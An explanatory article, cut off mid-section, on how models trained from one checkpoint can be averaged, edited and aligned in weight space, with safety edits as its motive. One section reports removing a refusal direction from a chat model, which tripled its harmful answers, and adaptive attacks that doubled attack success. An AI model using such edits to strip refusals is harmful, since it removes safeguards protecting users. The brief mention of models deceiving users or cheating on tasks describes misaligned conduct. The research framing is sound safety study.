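# Shared initialization and the transfer of safety edits between related models

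## What do models trained from one checkpoint share?

Shared initialization means starting two or more training runs from identical weights, the numbers that determine how a neural network turns an input into an output. When two language models start from the same pretrained weights, engineers can often average their weights to get one working model, or work out what training changed in one and add that change to the other. These methods mostly don't work on unrelated models. Safety researchers are interested because safety training is also a change to weights. If such changes transfer well between related models, a developer could restore a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests after later training has weakened it, or add that tendency to a new model, without repeating the original training. If they transfer badly, developers may release unsafe models that appear safe.

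### Weights, loss and checkpoints

A large language model processes text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its weights determine those probabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "open-weight" for models whose weights anyone can download. Most research on averaging and editing weights uses these models because it requires access to the weights. A model with seven billion weights ("7B") is small by current standards and common in research.

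Training lowers a model's loss, which measures its error. A language model's loss is the average of −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. Perfect prediction gives a loss of zero. With natural logarithms, the unit of loss is the nat. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes comparing developers' models by perplexity, which is *e* raised to the loss, so one extra nat multiplies perplexity by about 2.7. At each training step, a program computes the loss on a batch of text, calculates which way to move each weight to reduce it, and moves all the weights slightly in those directions. A checkpoint is a saved set of the weights at one point in training.

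Pretraining is the long first stage of training, which starts from random weights and uses a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more targeted dataset. It may train the model to imitate example answers, to prefer the better of two answers, or to earn a reward for answers that pass a check (reinforcement learning).

In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) documented a family of models built this way and released the intermediate checkpoints. They pretrained the 7B base model on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained it on another 100 billion chosen to strengthen skills such as mathematics and code, and finally on 50 billion that taught it to handle long documents. Four of these models make a convenient example.

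| Model | Role | Training after Olmo 3 Base |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Base | Base model | None |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | Chat version | Worked reasoning examples, example answers, preference pairs, reinforcement learning |
| Olmo 3 RL-Zero Math | Mathematics specialist | Reinforcement learning on mathematics |
| Olmo 3 RL-Zero Code | Coding specialist | Reinforcement learning on code |

The chat version, Instruct, was also trained on reasoning examples. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that the developers put it through a fine-tuning stage first meant for its sibling Olmo 3 Think, because this improved its mathematics and code without making its answers longer. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), reinforcement learning for the two specialists started directly from Base, so they missed the stages in which developers usually teach a model to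 refuse. Because these models are relatives, meaning models trained onward from one common checkpoint, one can ask whether arithmetic on the weights could give the mathematics specialist the chat version's refusals. Families can be much larger than these four models. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) lists 143 models descended from or merged within the family of a single checkpoint, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B.

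### Fine-tuning as a short move

A model with seven billion weights is a point in a space with seven billion dimensions, and training moves that point. Two common measures of the move are its length as a fraction of the original weight vector's length and the cosine similarity between the old and new weight vectors. Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point in exactly the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated.

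Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, measured the relative change and cosine similarity of the weights, layer by layer, in eight pairs of base and chat models. Fine-tuning changed all but two small blocks of the 339 blocks of numbers that make up Qwen2.5-7B, but the changes were small, averaging 1.5% with a cosine similarity of 0.9997. Across the eight pairs, the average change ranged from 0.6% in a Mistral model to 15.6% in the smallest Llama. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) reports similar figures for two older pairs, whose weights moved by no more than 8% of their original length.

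Further training can be long, though. Alibaba also made mathematics and coding specialists from Qwen2.5, and *A Comparative Study of Specialized LLMs as Dense Retrievers* (2025) puts their extra training at over 1 trillion tokens for mathematics and over 5.5 trillion for coding, which is closer to a second pretraining than to fine-tuning. Wang found cosine similarities of only 0.53 to 0.75 between four such specialists and their base. When the 1.5B specialists were blended with their base in varying proportions, the worst blends had a loss 6.7 to 7.8 nats above the specialist's own. That multiplies perplexity at least 800-fold, which makes these blends useless as language models.

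Models with a common ancestor do not always stay close, but their weights keep lasting traces of it. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, built statistical tests for whether two models began from separate random weights, and could still identify a descendant of Llama 2 after 750 billion tokens of further training. Similar behaviour is poor evidence of common ancestry, because a developer can distil a model, which means training a new network from unrelated weights to reproduce its outputs. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, could tell such copies from true descendants by the weights alone, in small networks and in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model.

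### Two meanings of one phrase

Zhu and colleagues' formal definition allows a model's "initial parameters" to be either random weights or the weights of a base model. This is harmless in the definition but causes a good deal of confusion elsewhere, because "shared initialization" can mean either that two models started from the same random weights or that they started from the same pretrained checkpoint.

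In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) trained pairs of image classifiers on the same task and tested blends of each pair's weights along the straight line between them. Accuracy held up along the whole line when both networks started from one pretrained checkpoint, but dropped partway, forming a barrier, when both started from the same random weights. The weights of the pretrained pairs also ended up closer together. On a set of photographs, the distance was 193 units, against 815 for networks trained from random weights. On chest X-rays the difference was much smaller, 200 against 255.

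The likely reason is that pretraining gives each hidden unit, a small computing element in the network, a particular function. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, argue that fine-tuning leaves those functions mostly unchanged, so unit 50 in one model still corresponds to unit 50 in another fine-tuned from the same checkpoint. Units with random weights have no settled function yet, so two training runs can give the same unit different functions.

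Language models give a more graded picture. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained "teacher" models to favour a particular animal, had them write sequences of numbers, and trained "student" models on those numbers. They then counted the runs in which the student favoured the animal more than any control student did. With small research models from the Pythia series, the figures were:

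- 97% when teacher and student came from the same pretrained checkpoint;
- 47% when they shared random weights but saw the pretraining data in a different order;
- 19% when they shared neither random weights nor data order.

The sizes of the effects differed even more. Among successful runs, the animal's probability rose by a median of 35 percentage points when the models shared a pretrained checkpoint, 6 when they shared random initial weights, and under 1 when they shared neither. In a second model series, OLMo, sharing random weights didn't visibly help, since 37% of runs succeeded with the same weights and 37% succeeded when both the weights and the pretraining text differed. Sharing a pretrained checkpoint therefore helps a great deal, while sharing random weights may help a little and sometimes not at all.

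Starting from the same checkpoint does not guarantee that models end up in the same basin, a region of weight space in which performance stays nearly constant. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) reports that fine-tuned versions of one pretrained language model sometimes settle in a small set of separate basins. As with the image classifiers, the test was whether performance held along the straight line between two models.

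### Four tests of whether models fit together

Two models are mutually legible when weights, weight changes, training data or reading tools from one work in the other without translation. That definition bundles together four questions with separate answers:

1. Can someone average the two models' weights and get a working model?
2. Can someone take a weight change made for one model, such as a task vector (fine-tuned weights minus the weights fine-tuning started from), and reuse it in the other?
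3. Does one model pick up traits by training on the other's output, even when that output never mentions the trait? Researchers call this subliminal learning.
4. Do tools for reading the internal activity of one model also work on the other?

A base model and its chat version will often pass all four tests. On the last, *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) found that fine-tuning barely changed the activity patterns inside three families of models, and gave this as the reason that tools for picking out features in a base model also work on its chat version.

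A pair of models can pass one test of compatibility and fail another, so calling them "compatible" means little without naming the test. Tang and colleagues found that preferences passed in both directions between Pythia models with 160 million and 410 million weights. Those two models differ in the number and width of their layers, so their weights do not pair up and cannot be averaged. Transfer succeeded in only 18% of runs, though that is far above chance. Swapping teacher and student could also greatly change how much of a preference transferred, so the compatibility was not fully mutual. The Qwen2.5 specialists descend from the same base and share its shape, yet they fail the averaging test.

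### Safety edits and how to score them

A weight-space safety edit is a change that someone makes directly to a model's weights, by calculation and without further training of that model, in order to alter its safety behaviour. The simplest kind adds a safety vector, the weights of a safety-trained model minus those of a counterpart without that training or with it removed:

new weights = target weights + λ × (safe weights − unsafe weights)

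Here λ sets the strength of the edit. Subtracting Olmo 3 Base from Olmo 3 Instruct would capture everything that chat training taught, including tone, format and reasoning habits as well as refusal. A cleaner comparison is between a chat model and a copy that has lost only its refusals. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) used such copies in *When Skills Meet Safety* to find the part of the weights most tied to refusal. When they removed the single strongest direction from the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B, the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 20% to 64%, while its score on a school mathematics test fell only from 80% to 79%. In that model, at least, an edit could weaken refusal without much loss of ordinary ability.

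Judging an edit takes several measurements. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. Wrongful refusal is the share of harmless requests that it declines, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. An edit that raises both rates may only have made the model more likely to refuse any request. Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully. This rate and the refusal rate need not add up to 100%, since a model can fail to refuse and still produce nonsense. Another model usually judges the answers. Ma and colleagues counted an answer as harmful only if two separate classifiers agreed, and this rule matched human labels on 84% of a 100-answer sample. Because judges make errors this often, a difference of two or three percentage points between models is weak evidence that they really differ.

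How the harmful requests reach the model matters more. A fixed test gives every model the same prompts, while an adaptive test lets an attacker, often an automated search, revise each prompt in response to the model under attack. On a fixed list of 400 requests, Ma and colleagues found two chat models about equally safe, with attack success rates of 20% for Qwen2.5-7B and 17% for Llama-3.1-8B. But on a sample of 50 requests, adaptive prompts doubled Qwen's rate from 24% to 48%, while Llama's rose only from 20% to 22%. This weakness is not limited to small models. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that skilled attackers, given ten attempts, still got past safeguards about half the time.

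Averaging or editing can also damage a model so badly that it refuses everything or answers incoherently, which makes its attack success rate misleadingly low. Ma and colleagues therefore report the model's ability alongside every safety figure, which makes this kind of false success easy to spot.

Refusal is also only one part of safety. A model that declines every request for help with a weapon may still deceive its user, cheat on a task it cannot complete, or take a destructive action when it controls a computer. Research on weight edits focuses mostly on refusal, partly because it is easy to score by checking whether the model helps with each request on a list. An edit that gave the Olmo mathematics specialist the chat version's refusals could score perfectly on such a list without changing how honest the model is.

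## When can two trained models be averaged without loss?

To average two models, a program takes the mean of each pair of weights that sit in the same position in the two networks. The result is the midpoint of the straight line between the models, and the other points on the line are blends in unequal proportions. If θ_A and θ_B are the two sets of weights, the blend at position α is:

θ(α) = (1 − α) × θ_A + α × θ_B

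Setting α to 0 gives model A, 1 gives model B and 0.5 gives the plain average. Researchers call this linear interpolation, and they judge a pair of models by what happens to the loss along the line. The loss barrier is the highest loss on the line minus the average loss of the two models:

barrier = max L(θ(α)) − ½ × [L(θ_A) + L(θ_B)], for α from 0 to 1

If two models each have a loss of 2.0 nats and the worst blend of their weights has a loss of 2.9, the loss barrier between them is 0.9 nats. When the barrier is near zero, the pair has linear mode connectivity. A "mode" is one of the many low-loss solutions that training can reach.

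The formula can give a positive barrier even when no blend has a higher loss than the worse of the two models. If model A has a loss of 2.0, model B has a loss of 3.0, and the loss climbs steadily from one to the other, the barrier is 0.5. *BUMP* (2026) therefore applies the definition only to models with about equal loss. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* instead compares each blend's loss with an average of the two models' losses, weighted in the same proportions as the blend, which gives a barrier of zero in this example.

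Researchers can test only some of the points on the line, so they could miss a narrow peak in the loss. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026), for example, checks image classifiers at steps of 0.1. The barrier also depends on the data used to measure the loss. Two chat models might show no barrier on encyclopedia text even if the model halfway between them no longer refuses requests that both would refuse, because ordinary text contains few occasions to refuse.

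### Curved paths and straight lines

In 2018, two groups found that separately trained networks usually have a path of low loss between them, even when the straight line crosses a high barrier. The papers were *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, by Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues, and *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, by Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues. The general phenomenon is called mode connectivity, and the paths are usually curved.

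Finding a curve takes extra training. One method keeps the two models fixed and adds a third set of weights, θ_C, which bends the path:

θ(t) = (1 − t)² × θ_A + 2t(1 − t) × θ_C + t² × θ_B

Training then adjusts θ_C until the loss is low along the whole curve. Such a curve is weak evidence that the two models can be averaged without loss, because an optimizer searched for it and it generally doesn't pass through their average.

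*Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) reports the same contrast in small GPT-2 models, with about 30 and 50 million weights, trained with AdamW and Muon, two optimizers that use different rules to turn gradients into weight updates. There was a barrier on the straight line between models, but it was much smaller along a path with one trained bend. The paper also proves that in a narrow enough network, the two optimizers can reach solutions with a real barrier between them.

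Straight low-loss paths are less common. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), researchers usually find them when the models share an early part of their training, or when someone has first reordered one model's hidden units to match the other's.

### How much training do two models have to share?

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, measured how much shared training is enough. Training normally uses small random batches of data, so two runs from identical weights drift apart if they see the data in a different order. The experiment tested when this randomness stops mattering:

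1. Train a network from random weights for *k* steps.
2. Copy it, so that there are two identical networks.
3. Train both copies to the end, each with its own random data order.
4. Blend the two finished networks and measure the barrier.

The copies share only their random starting weights when *k* = 0, and a partly trained checkpoint when *k* is larger. The barrier in this experiment is a rise in error (the percentage of images a network misclassifies). The researchers called a network stable if the rise was below two percentage points. They found the following thresholds for five image classifiers.

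| Network | Images | Stable from | Share of training completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Step 0 | 0% |
| VGG-16 | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | Large photographs (ImageNet) | Epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | Large photographs (ImageNet) | Epoch 18 | 20% |

Only LeNet, a very small network on an easy task, was stable from its random starting weights. The other networks needed some shared training first, but never more than a fifth of the total. A shared checkpoint from fairly early in training can therefore be enough for averaging, even where shared random weights are not.

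A fully pretrained checkpoint is well past these thresholds, but fine-tuning differs from the second half of this experiment because it usually switches to new data. Neyshabur and colleagues still found no barrier between their pretrained pairs. They also fine-tuned from checkpoints taken at different stages of pretraining, and later checkpoints gave better results until the benefit levelled off. Their explanation is that the network enters its final basin partway through pretraining, so fine-tuning from any later checkpoint leads to much the same place.

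### A region shared by fine-tuned models

A straight line covers very little of a space with millions of dimensions, so Neyshabur and colleagues defined a basin more strictly. The region must be convex, meaning it contains the entire straight line between any two of its points, and the loss must be higher just outside it. To find the edge, they extended the line between two fine-tuned models past both ends until performance dropped. For models fine-tuned on photographs, the average error in the basin was 21%, and the error at individual points was typically within 0.4 percentage points of that.

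Distance helps explain why pairs trained from random weights did not share such a basin. If two models have equal loss, the barrier between them is at most β × *d*² / 8, where *d* is the distance between their weights and β is the greatest curvature of the loss along the line between them. Song and Zheng argue that fine-tuned relatives merge well partly because they are close, which makes this kind of limit tighter. In the photograph experiments, the networks trained from random weights were about four times as far apart as the fine-tuned pairs, so the limit would be about 18 times as high if the curvature were equal.

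On chest X-rays, however, the networks trained from random weights were only 1.3 times as far apart as the fine-tuned ones, and they still had a barrier. Their internal features were far less alike, scoring 0.009 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1 in the first main block of layers, compared with 0.82 for two fine-tuned networks. Networks can evidently compute different features even when their weights are fairly close.

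Developers often fine-tune a model many times with different settings, keep the best version and discard the rest. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) relied on the shared basin to average the versions instead. In one experiment, they fine-tuned CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images and their captions, 72 times on ImageNet. They compared a uniform soup, the average of all 72 models, with a greedy soup, which is made by going through the models from best to worst and adding each one to the average only if accuracy on a separate set of images does not fall.

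| Method | Accuracy on ImageNet | Average accuracy on five harder variants |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 80.4% | 47.8% |
| Uniform soup | 80.0% | 51.5% |
| Greedy soup | 81.0% | 50.8% |
| Ensemble of all models | 81.2% | 50.8% |

The harder variants of ImageNet include sketches and unusual photographs of the same kinds of object. An ensemble runs every model and averages their outputs, so it takes many times as much computation to use as a soup, which is a single model. The soup nearly matched the ensemble on ImageNet, and both beat the best single model by about three points on the harder images. The uniform soup did slightly worse than the best single model on ImageNet, so a shared pretrained checkpoint does not make every fine-tuned version worth including. The greedy method leaves out versions that end up in another basin, which Wortsman and colleagues suggest can happen when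 high learning rates make each training step larger.

Gueta, Venezian and colleagues extended the idea to text in *Knowledge is a Region in Weight Space for Finetuned Language Models* (2023). They fine-tuned RoBERTa, an early language model, on a range of classification datasets and compared the resulting task vectors. The task vectors of models trained on the same dataset had such similar directions that a clustering program, using only the weights, grouped the models by dataset with 98% accuracy.

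The researchers then averaged five models fine-tuned on MNLI, a dataset that asks whether one sentence follows from another, in random proportions. The averages had lower loss than the fine-tuned models in 88% of comparisons. But when the researchers moved along a line past the fine-tuned models, the loss soon rose steeply. Fine-tuning seems to stop near the edge of a low-loss region, which would explain why averages often outperform the models they combine.

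Gueta and colleagues trained a new output layer on the target dataset for each blend before measuring its loss. This was necessary for comparing models with different tasks, but it could also repair some of the damage from blending, which makes the result more favourable than that of a plain averaging test.

Another of their experiments used two versions of RoBERTa that different groups had pretrained separately. After fine-tuning on the same datasets, the models clustered by pretrained checkpoint rather than by dataset. Apparently, models in many regions of weight space can do a given task, and the checkpoint determines which of those regions fine-tuning will reach.

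### Text classifiers that end up in separate basins

*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* presents evidence that models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model can settle in separate loss basins. The evidence comes mainly from 100 copies of BERT, an early Google language model, that other researchers had fine-tuned on MNLI. The copies differed only in the order of the training data and the random initial weights of a new output layer, yet they fell into two clusters. Blending models from the same cluster worked well, but blending models from different clusters raised the loss.

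The clusters had almost the same average accuracy on ordinary test questions, 84.4% and 83.9%. They differed on trick questions in which two sentences contain the same words but have different meanings. For example, "The judge thanked the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer thanked the judge", but a model that only checks for shared words will answer that it does. Models in the larger cluster got 30% of these questions right on average, and the 12 models in the smaller cluster got 10%. These 12 models seem to have learned to compare words while largely ignoring sentence structure.

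More training did not reliably fix this. In a similar experiment on recognizing paraphrases, models near the boundary between clusters sometimes moved to the better one, but those near the centre of either cluster became more settled there. A curved path between two MNLI models from different clusters kept the loss on ordinary questions nearly constant, but performance on the trick questions still got worse along the way. So a path can preserve the measured loss without preserving the behaviour a developer cares about.

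These findings seem to conflict with those of Gueta and colleagues, who found a single region on the same dataset. The model probably explains part of the difference. RoBERTa has the same design as BERT but had more pretraining, and its fine-tuned versions showed no clear clusters, although some barriers were just as high. Sample size may also matter. If 12% of runs end up in the smaller basin, as with BERT, a set of five runs will miss it about half the time. Both studies used small classifiers, so neither shows how often today's chat models split this way.

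### What a barrier reveals about how models work

*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2023) proposed a general link between barriers and behaviour. In the paper's definition, two models use the same mechanisms if the same changes to the input leave their performance unaffected. For example, a classifier that recognizes a boat by its shape should still work when the background changes, but one that relies on the water behind the boat will fail.

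In one experiment, a network was trained on photographs of ten kinds of object, each with a small added box whose position gave away the right answer. It learned to look for the box, while a second network, trained on the plain photographs, had to recognize the objects. A curved path of low loss connected the two networks, but the loss did not stay low along a straight path, even after the hidden units were reordered.

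From such results they conjectured that if two models have no low-loss straight path between them, they must use different mechanisms. They proved this for a simple network with one hidden layer on simplified data, and experiments with larger image classifiers supported it. The conjecture applies only after correcting for changes that leave a network's outputs the same, such as reordering its hidden units, because a network and its reordered copy can lack a low-loss straight path between them even though they give identical answers. The researchers allow that two models with different mechanisms can sometimes have such a path.

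The conjecture matters for fine-tuning, which often leaves a model linearly connected to its starting point. If the connection reflects shared mechanisms, fine-tuning may have left an unwanted mechanism in place. Lubana and colleagues tested this by training a network on images, 60% of which had the telltale box, then fine-tuning it on 2,500 images without boxes. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with their own method, which deliberately creates a barrier between the new model and the old one.

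| Test images | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning that creates a barrier |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7% | 74.1% |
| Box in the position that matches the object | 98.4% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random position | 23.6% | 73.4% |
| Box kept, but object replaced | 83.4% | 8.8% |

The last row shows how often the network gave the answer that the box indicated, so lower is better, and guessing would score about 10%. After ordinary fine-tuning, the network did well on images without boxes but went back to following the box whenever one appeared. A test on plain images alone would have missed this. The barrier method almost eliminated the network's reliance on the box, but it needed examples both with and without the box, so the developer had to know what the network was relying on.

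If language models behave similarly, safety training could teach a model to refuse the requests in its training data but leave the mechanism behind a harmful behaviour intact, so another prompt could still trigger the behaviour. This remains a hypothesis because the experiments covered only image classifiers with artificial clues.

Fine-tuning with a large learning rate also created a loss barrier between the original and fine-tuned networks and changed the mechanism the network used. Lubana and colleagues warn that large steps can also damage useful features learned in pretraining, which removes much of the reason to start from a pretrained model.

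### Why training settings affect averaging

Zhang, Theus and colleagues (2025), in *How Does the Optimizer Implicitly Bias the Model Merging Loss Landscape?*, studied how training settings affect the benefit of averaging. Their main explanation is the amount of randomness in training, which they estimate as:

noise scale = η / (B × (1 − μ))

Here η is the learning rate, B is the number of examples in each batch, and μ is the momentum, the fraction of each update that carries over into the next. A higher learning rate amplifies the random differences between batches, and smaller batches increase those differences. Raising μ from 0 to 0.9 multiplies the noise scale by ten.

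In most of their experiments, they branched two runs from one partly trained network, much as Frankle and colleagues had done, and then averaged the two resulting models. With an image classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, the averaged model was more accurate than the individual models by a median of 1.2 percentage points at a learning rate of 0.2, but only 0.2 points at a rate of 0.01. The individual models were about equally accurate, at roughly 75%, so ordinary test scores would not have shown which ones were better to average. Smaller batches also increased the gain, which was about one point for batches of 16 and almost zero for batches of 256.

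When the researchers varied learning rate and batch size together, the gain from averaging rose with the noise scale, peaked and then fell. It probably rose because noisier training gives the two models more varied features, which averaging can combine. Wortsman and colleagues had similarly found that their model soups gained more when the two task vectors pointed in more different directions. Too much noise makes training unstable, and the models can no longer be averaged well.

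A large gain from averaging doesn't always mean a good model. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on satellite images, the highest learning rate gave the largest gain, about four times that of the lowest. But the individual models trained at that rate were the worst, and a moderate rate produced the best averaged models.

There is less evidence for language models. A two-layer GPT model trained on simple children's stories also gained more from averaging when the learning rate was higher. Stronger weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, increased the gain further. The researchers did not run large-scale experiments, so the best settings for a modern chat model remain unknown.

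Two 2026 papers disagree about whether some models are easier to merge than others regardless of partner. *Will it Merge?* reports that fine-tuned models merge better when the base model already did well on the fine-tuning data, and that the most mergeable ones merge well with any partner. *Demystifying Mergeability* disputes that mergeability is a property of a single model, and looks for properties of each pair that predict success under different merging methods. Some of Zhang and colleagues' results support the second view. When they combined CLIP models fine-tuned on two different tasks, pairs with similar, moderately high learning rates did best, and models trained at the highest rate combined poorly with models trained at any other rate.

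## Why do unrelated models not fit together, and can they be aligned?

Two networks can compute exactly the same function and still have weights that do not correspond. A network with one input, two hidden units and one output is enough to show how. Each hidden unit applies ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into zero. Network A has input weights (1, −1) and output weights (1, −1), so it computes:

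A(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x

The first unit responds to positive inputs and the second to negative ones. Network B is a copy of A with the two units and their weights swapped. Its input weights are (−1, 1), its output weights are (−1, 1), and it also returns x for every input. But averaging A and B sets all four weights to zero, so the averaged network returns 0 for every input. Unequal blends also shrink the output. At position α on the line from A to B, the blend returns (1 − 2α)² × x, so a quarter of the way along, the output is only a quarter of x.

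Weight edits run into the same problem. Adding 0.5 to A's first output weight makes A return 1.5x for positive inputs and doesn't change its output for negative ones. Adding 0.5 to B's first output weight makes B return 0.5x for negative inputs and doesn't change its output for positive ones. Copying the edit by position would therefore change B's output for the wrong inputs, and shrink it instead of enlarging it. Swapping B's units back fixes both problems, because the two sets of weights are then identical.

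Reordering a network's hidden units is one function-preserving symmetry, meaning a change to the weights that leaves every output the same. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, calculated that a network with three hidden layers of 512 units has about 10^3498 equivalent orderings, and that the image classifier ResNet-50 has about 10^55109. The training data does not favour any of these orderings, so the random starting weights determine which one a network ends up with. Models fine-tuned from one pretrained checkpoint mostly avoid mismatched orderings because their units still correspond. For other pairs, researchers try re-basin alignment, which applies function-preserving symmetries to one or both models so that their weights correspond.

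### Reordering hidden units

In 2021, Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured that the order of the units explains nearly all the loss barriers between networks trained separately on the same task. In *REPAIR*'s (2022) version of the conjecture, if the networks are wide enough (each layer has many units) and were trained with stochastic gradient descent, their units can be reordered so that no barrier remains on the straight line between any two networks.

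Ainsworth and colleagues tested the idea with three algorithms. Each keeps network A fixed and looks for a new order for B's units:

- Activation matching runs both networks on the same data and pairs the units whose responses are most alike. Each layer is a separate assignment problem, which standard methods solve quickly.
- Weight matching needs no data. It looks for the order that brings B's weights closest to A's. Reordering one layer also rearranges the weights going into the next, so the layers interact, and finding the best order for a deep network is computationally intractable. The algorithm settles for a good one by solving one layer at a time, with the others fixed, until nothing changes. This usually takes between a few seconds and a few minutes.
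- Straight-through matching starts from the weight-matching solution and searches for the order that gives the lowest loss at the midpoint between the networks. It gave the best results, at a much higher computing cost.

All three methods removed the barrier between simple networks trained on handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, weight matching produced the first zero-barrier linear path between two separately trained ResNets, but only when the networks were much wider than usual. On ImageNet, the barrier fell by 67%.

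This method failed mainly on narrow networks. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2026) report in *Do We Really Need Permutations?* that, on CIFAR-10, it requires widening ResNet-20 by a factor of 32 and VGG-16 by a factor of 4. There are so many possible orders that a failed search cannot prove that none would work, and Ainsworth and colleagues thought that narrow networks might instead differ by some other kind of symmetry. They also found no linear connectivity early in training, and they constructed an artificial pair of solutions that no reordering can connect. The conjecture, if true, therefore depends partly on which solutions training tends to find.

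Averaging can fail for another reason even when the units line up. *REPAIR* describes a "variance collapse" in averaged networks, in which units respond less and less to differences between inputs through the layers, until the deepest units are nearly constant. The paper proposes rescaling the units' activity to the level found in the original networks.

Ito and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about the conjecture, since they found that very wide networks can be averaged without reordering. A larger version of the two-unit example shows how this could happen. Suppose the networks have four hidden units, A uses only the first two, B uses only the last two, and all their other weights are zero. Their average returns x/2, which is correct apart from its scale. Ito and colleagues observed a similar effect in very wide networks, where each network's weights have almost no response to the features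 that the other one uses, so the average behaves like an ensemble with shrunken outputs.

Averaging two ResNet-20s of 32 times the normal width reduced accuracy by 2.7 percentage points without reordering their units and by 5.1 points with weight matching, a difference within the variation between runs. After the researchers corrected the scale of the outputs, the loss barriers were only 0.09 and 0.17, respectively. A near-zero barrier between very wide networks is therefore weak evidence that the order of their units was the obstacle to averaging them.

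Designers can also try to stop units from being interchangeable, for example by fixing some of each unit's weights at constants that differ from unit to unit. In *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026), networks could merge without alignment when such measures gave each unit the same role in every training run. Breaking the mathematical symmetry did not always achieve this. Real data vary in far fewer ways than the number of inputs would allow, so a unit that receives no input from one pixel may recover its value from neighbouring pixels and take over another unit's role. In this account, whether units keep the same roles across runs depends on whether a role requires much larger weights in one unit than in another, because training favours small weights.

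### The wider symmetries of transformers

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and reordering units is not enough to align them. *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations* reports that, in models trained to fill in missing words, reordering gave consistently lower barriers than plain averaging but did not remove them. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* that transformers have further symmetries that reordering leaves out.

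A transformer carries a list of numbers for each token through all its layers. This list is the residual stream, and each layer reads from it, computes something and adds the result back. Attention blocks move information between tokens and contain several "heads" that work in parallel. Feed-forward blocks process each token separately, much like a larger version of the two-unit network. Each part allows its own changes:

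| Part of the transformer | Change that leaves the outputs the same |
|---|---|
| Feed-forward block | Reorder the hidden units |
| Attention block | Reorder the heads |
| Inside one attention head | Transform one weight matrix and undo the transformation in its partner |
| Residual stream | Rotate the stream, and adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it |

The change inside a head works because only the product of two matrices affects the result. To decide how much attention token x should pay to token y, a head computes a score from a query matrix W_Q and a key matrix W_K:

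score = (x W_Q)(y W_K)ᵀ = x (W_Q W_Kᵀ) yᵀ

For any invertible matrix M, W_Q can be replaced with W_Q M and W_K with W_K (M⁻¹)ᵀ without changing any score, because M and M⁻¹ cancel in the product W_Q W_Kᵀ. The individual weights may still look completely different. The matrices that determine what information the head passes on can be changed in the same way. Some designs allow fewer such changes. For example, the rotary method of encoding word order restricts what M can be.

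Rotating a transformer's residual stream leaves its output unchanged if the matrices that read from and write to the stream are adjusted to match. If R is the rotation, each matrix W that reads from the stream becomes RᵀW, and each matrix that writes to it becomes WR. This works because RMSNorm, a common normalization step, divides the stream by its overall size, which a rotation doesn't change. LayerNorm, an older alternative, can be rewritten exactly in this form. Two separately trained transformers can therefore represent the same feature in different directions, spread across many coordinates, and no reordering of the coordinates would line them up.

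Rotations can also help match models of different widths, because a narrow stream can fit inside a wider one without changing the narrower model's outputs. Theus and colleagues aligned image transformers with streams of 256 and 512 numbers. They found blends with no added loss when the larger model had the greater share.

### Learning the alignment from the loss

Weight matching extends to these symmetries and still uses no data. It calculates the rotation that brings the two models' residual-stream weights closest together, pairs up heads by comparing the products that determine their behaviour, and pairs up feed-forward units as before.

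Learned matching starts from that solution and improves it by training. At each step, a program blends model A with the transformed model B, measures the blend's loss on some data, and adjusts the transformation to reduce that loss. The program changes only the transformation, so both original models still compute exactly what they did before. Theus and colleagues compared the methods on small transformers trained from different random weights.

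| Method | Barrier, image classifier (CIFAR-10) | Barrier, small GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 1.69 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, reordering the residual stream | 0.45 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching, rotating the residual stream | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The last two rows differ only in what they allow in the residual stream, so rotation accounts for most of the remaining improvement.

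In June 2026, *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* extended this approach to much larger models. Its method, dual learned matching, gives each model its own transformation, π_A or π_B, and trains both together:

blend = λ × π_A(θ_A) + (1 − λ) × π_B(θ_B)

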